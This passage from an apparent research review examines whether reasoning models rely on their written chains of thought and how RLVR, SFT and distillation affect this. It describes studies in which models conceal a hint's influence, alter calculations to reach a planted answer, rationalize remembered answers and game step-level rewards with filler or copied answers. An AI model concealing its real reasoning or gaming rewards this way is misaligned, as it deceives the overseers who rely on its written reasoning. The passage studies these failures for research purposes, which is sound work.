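Jia and Mu say that the 7-billion-parameter model resists altered steps because reinforcement learning gave it a habit of checking itself. R1 may have acquired such a habit that way, but the smaller model could only have copied it from R1's text. The measurement is still valid evidence that imitation can make a model resist altered steps, but we can learn little from it about RLVR.

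The same correction weakens *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* more, because the paper did not test R1 itself. The two models that Basu and Chakraborty call DeepSeek-R1 are R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and the "DeepSeek-R1" in their study of attention is a third distilled model, with 7 billion parameters.

They cite results from OpenAI and DeepSeek as independent confirmation that reinforcement learning makes the written steps matter. Correctly labelled, DeepSeek's results are evidence for imitation instead. If the scores can be trusted, imitation did at least as well as reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. On film reviews, OpenAI's o4-mini is still well ahead, but the evidence for reinforcement learning there now comes from only one company's model.

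Basu and Chakraborty also compare DeepSeek-V3.2 with the 32-billion-parameter model as two models from the same laboratory that differ in training. But the smaller one is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned, so the two also differ in pre-training.

Li, Yang and colleagues tried to compare like with like by pairing Qwen2.5 models with R1-Distill models of the same architecture. But the distilled models had only SFT, so the small differences in overall agreement can't show that RLVR has little effect.

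The pairs are also less closely matched than they look. According to *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026), the 14-billion-parameter distilled model started from the general Qwen2.5 base model, but the 7-billion-parameter one started from Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra pre-training on mathematics. The two models in the smallest pair had therefore learned from different text before DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

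Wang, Li and colleagues label the R1-Distill models correctly, but much of their comparison is between distilled models with different teachers. Their comparison group includes the smaller Qwen3 models, which are largely distilled, and Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft trained by SFT on output from OpenAI's o3-mini. Microsoft used reinforcement learning only for a separate "plus" version of that model. The experiment with further training avoids this problem because Wang, Li and colleagues ran both the GRPO and the SFT themselves.

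Boppana and colleagues treat R1 and its distilled versions as one series of increasing size, although their training also differs. On MMLU-Redux, probes could read the final answer earlier in larger models. For R1, with 671 billion parameters, probe accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, while for the distilled models with 7 to 32 billion parameters it stayed flat until late in the chain. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models already know more of the answers. That is plausible, but R1 was trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, and the distilled models with SFT alone. Only the comparisons among the distilled models hold the training method fixed.

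Even studies that classify the R1-Distill models correctly disagree about them. Fu and colleagues treat them as distilled and conclude that distillation raises accuracy on familiar kinds of problems while strengthening misleading correlations. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) also puts them in a separate category, and finds that they rely on their chains more than other models do. The paper suggests that R1's text taught them procedures they could apply widely. It also notes that they had no later training on human preferences, which might have pushed them toward reasoning that people like to read. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet. The disagreement may come from the tasks, because Fu and colleagues used arithmetic, mathematics and formal logic, while the other paper used softer reasoning tasks.

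### One altered step, several verdicts

Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model resists a false step. Suppose a shop has 6 boxes of 12 pencils and 5 loose pencils, and a model has to find the total. It writes 6 × 12 = 72, then 72 + 5 = 77. An experimenter changes the 72 to 82, removes everything after it, and has the model continue. The model might do any of these things:

- Follow the error: it writes 82 + 5 = 87 and answers 87.
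- Return silently: it writes 72 + 5 = 77 and answers 77, without mentioning the 82.
- Reject the error openly: it writes that 6 × 12 is 72 rather than 82, and answers 77.

Only the silent return is skipping. The table applies the scoring rules of five studies to this case.

| Study | Follows the error | Returns silently | Rejects it openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Mu | Error propagation | Silent bypass | Self-correction |
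| Anand | Error propagation | Unfaithful | Recovery |
| *RFEval* | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Weak reasoning | Strong reasoning | Strong reasoning |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Step matters | Step doesn't matter | Step doesn't matter |

The studies in the last two rows use slightly modified versions of the original methods. Wang, Li and colleagues add a false cue to a finished chain instead of changing a number, and Basu and Chakraborty delete a sentence. Both studies check only the final answer, so they can't distinguish a model that silently returns to its original answer from one that openly rejects the edit.

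Tests that require an answer immediately after the altered step, such as the True Thinking Score, have the same difficulty for another reason. The model has no room to write the correction "6 × 12 is 72". A model that would have pointed out the mistake has to answer 77 immediately, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that never read the step.

If a model follows fewer errors after RLVR, it may be skipping more of its written steps or checking them better. We can't tell which from a study that reports only how often the answer changed.

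Basu and Chakraborty measured checking separately. They put an arithmetic error into a chain and asked the model whether the chain was correct. They also showed models a chain with a wrong final answer attached and asked whether the models agreed. Across 11 models, those that depended more on individual steps also tended to accept the wrong answer more often. The correlation was 0.53, with a p-value of 0.09, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, training a model to resist misleading text could also make it pay less attention to its own written steps.

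#### Open corrections in RFEval

Under *RFEval*'s published formula, a model that openly rejects the planted text can score 0, which looks odd. An output must pass on both consistency and influence, and it passes on influence only if the planted text changes what the reasoning or the answer supports. In the pencil example, a model that openly rejects the 82 passes on consistency because it identifies the flaw. But its reasoning and answer both still support 77, so it fails on influence and scores 0.

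The score can depend on when the model notices the mistake. Suppose the model accepts the 82, reasons its way to 87, and notices the mistake only in the explanation it writes after its reasoning, where it corrects its answer to 77. Because the result of its reasoning changed from 77 to 87, the model meets the influence criterion and counts as faithful, with a score of 1. It would have scored 0 if it had caught the mistake immediately.

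This also affects the benchmark's main result, because every output that fails on influence alone is an open correction. Its new reasoning supports the original answer, which the planted text contradicted, and it must have identified the flaw to pass on consistency.

Most of MiMo-7B's failures after SFT and RLVR were on the influence test. If those outputs passed the consistency test, the model was catching errors openly, and much of its 14-point fall in faithfulness reflects better checking. If they failed both tests, the model was returning to its original answer without saying so, and the fall still supports the outcome-reward view. The paper doesn't explain how it classifies outputs that fail both. One appendix describes explicit self-correction as relatively rare, which supports the second reading, but it gives no count.

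The appendices contain no direct reply to this objection. In one example, a Llama-Nemotron model answers a question about the shortest distance between two points. The planted reasoning leads to 16. The model correctly writes that this is the square of the distance and returns to 4, which seems to have been its original answer. This output scores 0 by the formula, but the paper doesn't give its score.

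Another example is labeled "faithful self-correction". Magistral-Small had to choose the situation in which a confession would be inadmissible. The planted text argued for option C, but the model questioned it and chose A. Under the formula, this counts as faithful only if the model's original answer was not A, and the example omits that answer.

The nearest thing to a reply concerns closed models. Because outsiders can't edit these models' reasoning, the researchers put the planted text in an earlier conversation turn and asked the model to continue. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 13.3 percent. They explain that GPT-5.1 often criticized the text as somebody else's work. They accept that this was factually correct, but say it breaks the assumption that the model is reasoning from the planted premise. That is a fair reason to set these results aside,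 as they do, but it doesn't explain why a model that treats the text as its own and then corrects it should also score 0.

GPT-5.1's detailed scores are hard to reconcile with that account. A model that openly rejects the flaw and returns to its first answer should pass on consistency and fail on influence, but GPT-5.1 passed on consistency in about 10 percent of cases and on influence in about 97 percent. Either it usually did something else, or the scoring program doesn't exactly match the formula. The benchmark's judge recorded whether each output identified the flaw, so the researchers could probably settle this by recounting.

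#### How much the judge decides

Separating silent returns from open rejections requires reading the text, and the result depends heavily on the reader's instructions. Jia and Mu took the 15,336 continuations in which Gemma had not followed the error and had a language model relabel the same set under four prompts. The share labeled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0 percent with the prompt strictest about silent bypass to 89.2 percent with the prompt strictest about self-correction.

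The share of error propagation could not have changed, because Jia and Mu left those cases out of the test. Better evidence that this category is stable comes from two people who independently labelled 500 continuations. They always agreed on whether the model had followed the error, and their final labels matched the automatic ones on that point in 96.2 percent of cases. When all three categories were compared, the match fell to 76.0 percent. Most mismatches were cases that the automatic judge labelled self-correction and both people labelled silent bypass.

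These human labels suggest that the high figures for silent bypass are closer to the truth. Labels from the prompt strictest about self-correction matched the human labels 84 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the prompt behind the published results. This casts doubt on the published MMLU figures for the distilled model, in which the original judge classified 46.0 percent of the errors as openly corrected and 51.3 percent as silently bypassed. If the judge made the same mistake there as with Gemma, the model silently bypassed more of the errors and openly corrected fewer.

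Hint tests are also hard to compare across studies. In *Lie to Me* (2026), R1 mentioned an influential hint 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent in Anthropic's test. The paper gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model behind the online service it used, and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint. The 36-point gap between these two tests of nominally the same model is larger than most of the training effects in this dispute.

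### Where reinforcement learning starts

Studies of RLVR also start from different models. Yu and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model, Wen and colleagues a base model, and Xiong and colleagues models that had already learned to reason at length. Because these studies also used different measures, it is hard to tell how the starting model affected their results. MiMo-7B is a rare case in which two starting points were compared on the same measure. Its *RFEval* score fell clearly only when RLVR came after SFT.

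The starting point is likely to matter because GRPO can strengthen only the kinds of solution that a model already writes at least occasionally. To measure how varied these solutions are, Matsutani and colleagues sampled 256 solutions to each problem from models at different stages of training and grouped those with similar wording. The table shows the average number of groups per problem on AIME 2024 for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

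| Training | Groups of right solutions | Groups of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| RLVR only | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| SFT only | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 22.5 | 22.6 |

After SFT, there are about five times as many kinds of correct solution for RLVR to reinforce. In some of them, the model may not use the steps it writes. If those solutions are more accurate, RLVR can make them more common, while a base model might rarely produce any. This could explain why MiMo's score fell only after SFT, but it is a guess for now, because grouping solutions by their wording can't show whether the model used what it wrote.

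#### Olmo 3 at four stages

In a 2026 forum post, Arav Dhoot followed a single model, Olmo 3, through its training. The Allen Institute for AI has released versions of it from four successive stages: pre-training, SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) and RLVR. DPO trains a model to favor the preferred response in each pair it is given.

Dhoot chose 100 MMLU-Pro questions that the pre-trained model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. He added a wrong answer to each question, inside a block of data that looked like an answer key, and sampled 20 responses per question from each version of the model. A judge model recorded how often each version gave the planted answer and, when it did, whether its chain of thought hid the hint's influence. This measures whether the model conceals the hint, but not whether its answer depended on the steps it wrote.

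The pre-trained model followed the hint about one time in ten and had the highest concealment rate. That rate means little, because most of these responses were long and repetitive and never engaged with the hint. After SFT, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often but had the lowest concealment rate, 43 percent. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the key had a different one, and switched to the key's answer.

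The rate of concealment rose above 50 percent after DPO. In an estimated 42 percent of the responses that Dhoot examined, the model quietly changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or altered a calculation to reach the planted answer. RLVR then made the model less likely to follow the hint, but barely changed how often it concealed the hint's influence when it did follow it.

The altered calculations are the most relevant to skipping. They look like derivations written to fit an answer the model already had. Confirming that would require changing one of those steps and checking whether the answer changed.

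The study is small and covers one family of models with one simple kind of hint. It includes only questions the pre-trained model could already solve. Each concealment rate is calculated only from the responses that followed the hint, which may come from different questions at each stage. A smaller test, with 60 graduate-level science questions, showed the same general pattern with more noise.

The comparison used to attribute the drop in Olmo-3-7B's *RFEval* score to RLVR may not isolate RLVR's effect. If the researchers used the final released model, it had also been through DPO, which may have caused some of the drop. The larger drop in MiMo would still need an explanation.

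### An experiment that could separate the causes

A controlled experiment would start from one base model and train it in four ways on the same questions:

1. SFT on another model's worked solutions.
2. RLVR alone.
3. SFT on those worked solutions, then RLVR.
4. SFT on correct solutions written by the model from the second run.

The fourth version is meant to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the text. It would learn from the RLVR model's own writing, so if it skipped more steps than the RLVR model did, imitation would be the likely cause. Each run would need several random seeds, and DPO would need its own run.

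The models also have to be equally able, or the experiment would again confuse the effects of training with those of difficulty. Researchers could save each model at many points during training, then compare versions whose accuracy matches both with a chain and without one. Every model should be tested on the same questions, ranging from easy to hard. Jia and Mu tested each model on the questions it had answered correctly, as did Wang, Li and colleagues, so the models in each study were tested on different sets.

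The researchers would alter a step in each model's own correct solution, have the model continue, and count separately how often it follows the error, silently returns to the correct solution, or openly rejects the error. People would check a sample of the labels. The position of the altered step also matters. Jia and Mu found that Gemma followed 33.5 percent of errors placed a quarter of the way through a chain and 22.5 percent of those placed three quarters of the way through. It followed 19.7 percent when one or two steps remained and 41.0 percent when nine or more did. Since SFT on a reasoning model's text can make chains much longer, a fair test should compare steps with similar amounts of text remaining.

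The settings for generating text should be the same for every model too. *RFEval* penalized repeated words for all models except the Qwen models, and this penalty could affect how readily a model restates or corrects a planted step.

The three views predict different results. If outcome rewards teach skipping, silent returns should be more common in the RLVR versions than in the SFT version of equal ability. If imitation causes skipping, both versions trained only by SFT should return silently more often, while the RLVR version should openly reject more errors. If difficulty matters most, versions with the same accuracy without a chain should differ little, and all of them should skip more on easier questions. Alternatively, only the combination of SFT and RLVR may increase skipping, as a literal reading of MiMo's scores suggests.

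Yu and colleagues' work with small models shows that none of this requires a frontier model. A cheaper first step would be to alter the written steps of the models that Matsutani and colleagues studied. At each of three sizes, these include a base model, one trained with RLVR, one with SFT and one with both. Several developers trained them on different data, so this test couldn't identify what caused a difference in skipping. But it would show whether the models differ greatly when they all take the same test.

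## Whether the cause is reinforcement learning or what it rewards

Reinforcement learning and the outcome reward are usually used together, so a rise in skipping after RLVR doesn't show which of them caused it. Several groups have kept reinforcement learning but changed the reward, the way the algorithm spreads it over the steps, or the model that training starts from. If one of these changes makes a model use its steps, reinforcement learning itself isn't the cause.

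### A few worked solutions before RLVR

After RLVR, the three-billion-parameter Qwen model that Yu and colleagues trained wrote chains that barely affected its answers on many puzzles. The model may have written useful chains for these puzzles too rarely for the reward to reinforce them. To test this, the researchers picked eight tasks on which both CIR (how much the answer depends on the chain) and SR (whether another model can work from the chain alone) had ended near zero. The tasks included rotating a grid of numbers, counting the 1s in a binary number, small sudokus and problems from the board game Go.

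Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on 2, 8, 64 or 512 worked solutions, then ran RLVR with the usual outcome reward. The solutions came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which was told to explain each step as if to a student. Yu and colleagues left the separate final answer out of the fine-tuning to teach the model a way of working rather than the answers. The table shows approximate values at the end of RLVR.

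| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The reward and the algorithm were the same in every run, but CIR fell during RLVR without SFT and rose with it. So an outcome reward can strengthen a model's use of its chain if the model already writes useful chains. Accuracy levelled off at about 30 percent without worked solutions and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets. This gain supports the same conclusion, because a model that ignored its new steps should have gained little from them, and 64 solutions are probably too few to teach it the answers.

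The model may still not use every step. o3-mini's reasoning had to lead a reader to the answer, so it often contains the result even without the separate answer line. A model can learn to write the result at the end of its chain and copy it, which raises CIR regardless of what the earlier steps contain. In the sample chain that Yu and colleagues print as an improvement, the model works out the first row of a cropped grid as 5 8, but near the end it writes that row as 5 5 in the finished grid.

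Their result also seems to conflict with *RFEval*, where MiMo-7B's score fell clearly only when RLVR followed SFT. The two may be compatible, because *RFEval* can count a correction as a failure even when the model makes it openly, and developers use far more than 512 examples for SFT. A small set of good examples could help a model use its steps even if a very large set doesn't.

### When the chain disappears during training

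SFT also preserved the written reasoning in a study of forecasting. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. The model gained 3 points for a correct prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one. It also gained or lost half a point depending on whether it used the thinking tags, and another half depending on whether it marked its answer.

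Mule and colleagues first ran DAPO, a variant of GRPO, without any earlier supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning but still received the points for format. They then penalized responses shorter than 600 characters and adjusted another training setting. The model then repeated three or four sentences before its prediction.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a small set of explanations from papers that had compared the two ideas, and ran reinforcement learning again. With DAPO, the reasoning chains stayed coherent. With Dr. GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the chains became shorter and superficial during training. For example, the model would prefer an idea for being "more recent" when neither description contained a date. Both runs used the same reward and started from the same kind of fine-tuned model, so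 the details of the algorithm may matter too.

The coherent chains didn't make the model more accurate. Mule and colleagues counted a prediction as right only if the model chose the better idea in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The version whose chains had collapsed scored 72.7 percent, and both versions that started from the papers' explanations scored 71.4 percent. A version fine-tuned to give only the label scored 77.1 percent. On a test set built by another group, the two versions with coherent chains scored 61.8 and 56.5 percent, while the other three fine-tuned versions scored between 63.4 and 67.5 percent.

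These scores suggest that the model didn't need its chain of thought for this task. SFT gave it readable reasoning that it may then have skipped. Mule and colleagues judged the chains by reading them and didn't alter any steps, so we can't tell whether the model used them.

### Rewarding the chain as well as the answer

Worked solutions from a stronger model aren't always available. Yu and colleagues therefore tried a second remedy that doesn't need them. They kept the outcome reward r and added one of their own measures for each solution:

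- reward = r + α × SR
- reward = r + β × CIR

To save computation, the researchers measured CIR at ten points in the chain instead of after every token. Reward weights of 1 worked best. Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both measures, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with the CIR reward ended at about the same accuracy too, but improved more slowly at first. The researchers couldn't afford repeat runs with the SR reward, which requires calls to GPT-4o-mini throughout training. Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the model began with almost no right answers.

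The comparison changes only the reward, so it is good evidence that the outcome reward was part of the problem. But once training rewards a measure, a model may learn to score well on it without coming to depend on its steps. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that an outcome reward is harder to exploit if the answer checker is reliable.

#### How a model could exploit SR and CIR

Copying the question into the chain could raise a model's SR, because GPT-4o-mini would then receive the question both times. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter version that also removes any paraphrase of the question. Scores on the stricter version still rose, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain.

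Reasoning chains from models trained with the extra rewards more often contained concrete steps and calculations, though their wording was less varied than after SFT. This comparison isn't fully independent, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the chains and supplied the SR reward.

SR and CIR can also be high when the steps in a chain don't lead to the model's answer. SR doesn't compare GPT-4o-mini's answers with the model's own, so a clear chain that leads to a different answer can still score 1. With α = 1, a wrong answer with such a chain earns 1 point, the same as a right answer with a useless chain. CIR is high whenever the model's answer becomes likely only near the end of the chain, so a model could score well by filling the chain with anything, writing an answer on the last line, and copying it.

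Some sample chains show why this matters. One puzzle asks for the fewest swaps that would make a string of 1s and 0s alternate. The model trained with the CIR reward lists 39 three-digit numbers without deriving them and concludes the answer is 557. The model trained with the SR reward works out that two patterns each need 10 swaps, then gives the minimum as −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". Other samples are much better, including one that writes out a grid after each operation. A few examples can't show how common the bad chains are.

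The strongest reply to the objection is that rewarding either CIR or SR also raised the other. Copying an answer from the last line should raise CIR but not SR, because the answer is deleted before SR is measured. Still, neither measure tests individual steps, and Yu and colleagues didn't alter a step in the new chains to see whether the answer changed with it.

A newer method, *CRoS* (2026), closes one of these loopholes. It also adds a reward for the chain's causal effect on the answer, but only when the answer is right, so a model can't get this reward by writing an influential chain that leads to a wrong answer.

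### Making the model forget its answers

Wang, Li and colleagues found that models sometimes take an answer from memory and write a chain of reasoning to justify it, which they argue distorts GRPO's reward. They tried to weaken this shortcut without changing the outcome reward.

If four of sixteen solutions reach the right answer by reasoning and the rest are wrong, each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73. If eight of the wrong solutions instead get the right answer from memory, the average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the advantage of every right solution falls to about 0.58. Training then strengthens each of the four reasoned solutions only a third as much as before, and strengthens each of the eight remembered ones by the same amount.

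Their method, forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning (FARL), adds a step to each round of training:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to each question, and GRPO updates it in the usual way.
2. An unlearning step, called negative preference optimization, makes the model less likely to produce the memorized answer to the same question.
3. The next round begins with the updated model.

They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions, then repeated their test with a false cue and a planted answer. The table gives percentages.

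| Training | Followed the cue | Gave the planted answer | Accuracy, mathematics and logic | Accuracy, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 38.1 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| GRPO | 25.9 | 26.2 | 86.9 | 74.5 |
| FARL | 19.7 | 23.4 | 89.1 | 75.7 |

FARL did better than GRPO on every test, but GRPO alone produced most of the improvement. The unlearning step lowered the rate of planted answers by only another 2.8 points and added about 8 percent to the training time.

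Neither of the two perturbation tests was part of the reward, so the model is less likely to have learned to game them. But a model can also resist the cue by ignoring its chain of thought. Unlearning may hide a remembered answer rather than remove it, in which case the model could still retrieve it after writing some text.

If FARL works as intended, answering from memory becomes less accurate, so the outcome reward reinforces it less. A developer could then reduce skipping without changing the reward.

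### Two methods called FaithRL

In February 2026, two groups independently published training methods named FaithRL. Both give credit to individual steps, and both work mainly on questions that come with documents. In both, a step is "faithful" if the documents support it, whether or not the answer depends on it.

#### Credit for using the required evidence

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that require facts from several documents. The dataset lists the facts each question needs. A verifier checks whether each step relies only on those facts, so it can reject a true but irrelevant statement.

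The method then changes which steps receive GRPO's advantage. A positive advantage goes only to a solution's supported steps, and a negative one only to its unsupported steps. For example, if a correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and two of its six steps are unsupported, the four supported steps get 1.73 and the other two get 0, whereas ordinary GRPO would reinforce all six.

The method also changes the outcome reward to discourage guessing. Some questions are missing a crucial document, and the model should refuse to answer these. If the starting model is right on 60 percent of questions and gives a false answer on 16 percent, a right answer earns 0.16, a false one loses 0.60, and a needless refusal earns 0.

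During Qwen's training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4 to 82.5 percent, but it did not improve meaningfully under ordinary GRPO. Qwen's average accuracy was 82.4 percent after this training and 82.8 percent after GRPO, while its rate of false answers was about half as high (7.3 compared with 14.4 percent). Both changes to the training were necessary for this result, as step credit alone lowered accuracy to 77.8 percent.

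We would expect training that rewards supported steps to produce more of them. Gui and colleagues therefore also tested the model on grade-school mathematics, which wasn't in the training data. They used a language model to compare each sentence with a reference solution. Among correctly answered problems, 68.3 percent of steps were supported, compared with 52.3 percent after GRPO. Accuracy was also 14.6 points higher. The better reasoning therefore carried over to a task where the verifier had given no reward.

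But a model could write a well-supported step and still take its answer from elsewhere. The questions with missing documents make this harder, because a model that ignores the documents would probably often answer when it should refuse. Still, these questions only test whether the model uses the documents, which it could do without using the steps it writes about them. To test whether it uses those steps, Gui and colleagues would have had to change a supported step and see whether the answer changed.

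#### Credit for each supported sentence

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Before they trained it further, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave answers supported by a news article 67.4 percent of the time, but only 6 percent of its reasoning chains were free of unsupported sentences. Training it with ordinary GRPO raised the share of supported answers but lowered the share of chains without unsupported sentences.

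The method uses a small model to check every sentence in the chain for unsupported claims. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets a reward of −1. If the answer is right, each supported sentence gets 1 and each unsupported one gets −1. The method also cuts the chain just before its first unsupported sentence and has the reasoning model write a new continuation from there. Training can then compare two solutions that begin the same way, one with the unsupported sentence and one with the new continuation.

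The model in this study began to game the scoring by writing true sentences that added nothing, because each one earned a reward. Nie and colleagues responded with two penalties. One applies to repeated phrases. The other compares each sentence with the most similar earlier sentence and subtracts 0.2 for the first close repeat, 0.4 for the second and so on. The third close repeat of a supported sentence therefore earns 0.4 instead of 1.

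With the full method, the distilled model's answers scored 62.3 on average, measured by word overlap with the reference answers. Removing the penalty for repeated phrases lowered the score to 54.7, so repetition was a serious problem. Removing the penalty for similar sentences lowered it only to 61.1. A model could still avoid both penalties by writing a different irrelevant fact from the document each time.

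In one test, Nie and colleagues came closer to measuring whether a model uses the steps it writes. They removed steps to find the ones most relevant to the answer, then counted unsupported sentences among those. In chains with correct answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 19.3 to 5.0 percent for the distilled model, and from 7.0 to 4.9 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. The gains therefore weren't limited to steps that matter little to the answer. Nie and colleagues didn't report how many steps mattered, so the test doesn't show whether the model depends on more of its steps than before.

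GPT-5.2 also wrote new questions based on the model's unsupported sentences. The distilled model's answers to these questions were supported 40.5 percent of the time before training, 52.9 percent after GRPO and 65.5 percent after training with the paper's method. The model seems to have misread the article when it wrote the unsupported sentences, even where its original answer was right.

### Rewarding a step when its removal changes the answer

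Basu and Chakraborty propose the reward closest to the definition of skipping. Their method, contrastive step reinforcement (CoSR), removes a random step during training, then rewards the model if its answer changes and penalizes it if it doesn't.

A model can earn this reward by becoming fragile, so that removing any sentence changes its answer. The reward also penalizes useful redundancy, because a model loses points for any check whose removal leaves the answer unchanged.

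A second version, LC-CoSR, is supposed to guarantee that training doesn't reduce the model's dependence on its steps. It measures how far the probabilities of possible answers move when a step is missing:

V = average of KL( P(answer | question, all steps) ‖ P(answer | question, all steps but one) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Training must keep V above a chosen minimum.

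Basu and Chakraborty compared the methods on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using 200 grade-school mathematics problems. The average reward was −0.343 for GRPO, −0.331 for FARL, −0.141 for CoSR and −0.129 for LC-CoSR. They describe this reward as task performance, but they list correctness as GRPO's training signal and step necessity as CoSR's. If each average includes the method's own signal, the numbers aren't comparable.

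The guarantee is empty because any model would meet it. They set the minimum for V at −0.05, and V is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. During training, V stayed at about 0.0000035, so removing a step hardly changed the answer's probabilities. By their own measure, the model was still barely using individual steps.

The experiment didn't measure necessity or sufficiency after training, and the paper says this remains to be done. So the results don't show that CoSR reduces skipping, though a better test might.

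### Whether the remedies work in large models

None of these groups has shown the effect in a frontier model. Yu and colleagues tried their remedies on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and left out the 7-billion-parameter model because it already did well on the tasks. The largest models in the other experiments have 8 billion parameters. Both Wang, Li and colleagues and Nie and colleagues say larger models may behave differently.

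One obstacle to using these rewards is the extra computation and data they require. The CIR reward needs ten forced answers for every solution, and the SR reward needs two calls to another model. Both FaithRL methods need a verifier for every step, and Gui and colleagues' version also needs data that list the evidence for each question. They report that this added less than 15 percent to the resources needed for training, but their tasks have short chains and clear evidence. The support for each step of a long proof or a large program is much harder to specify.

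A more capable model may also exploit these rewards more easily, because it already has the answer to more problems when the chain begins. A reward such as CIR encourages it to keep that answer out of its predictions until the chain is nearly finished. A test that cuts the chain short would then make the chain look essential, even though the model was still skipping its steps.
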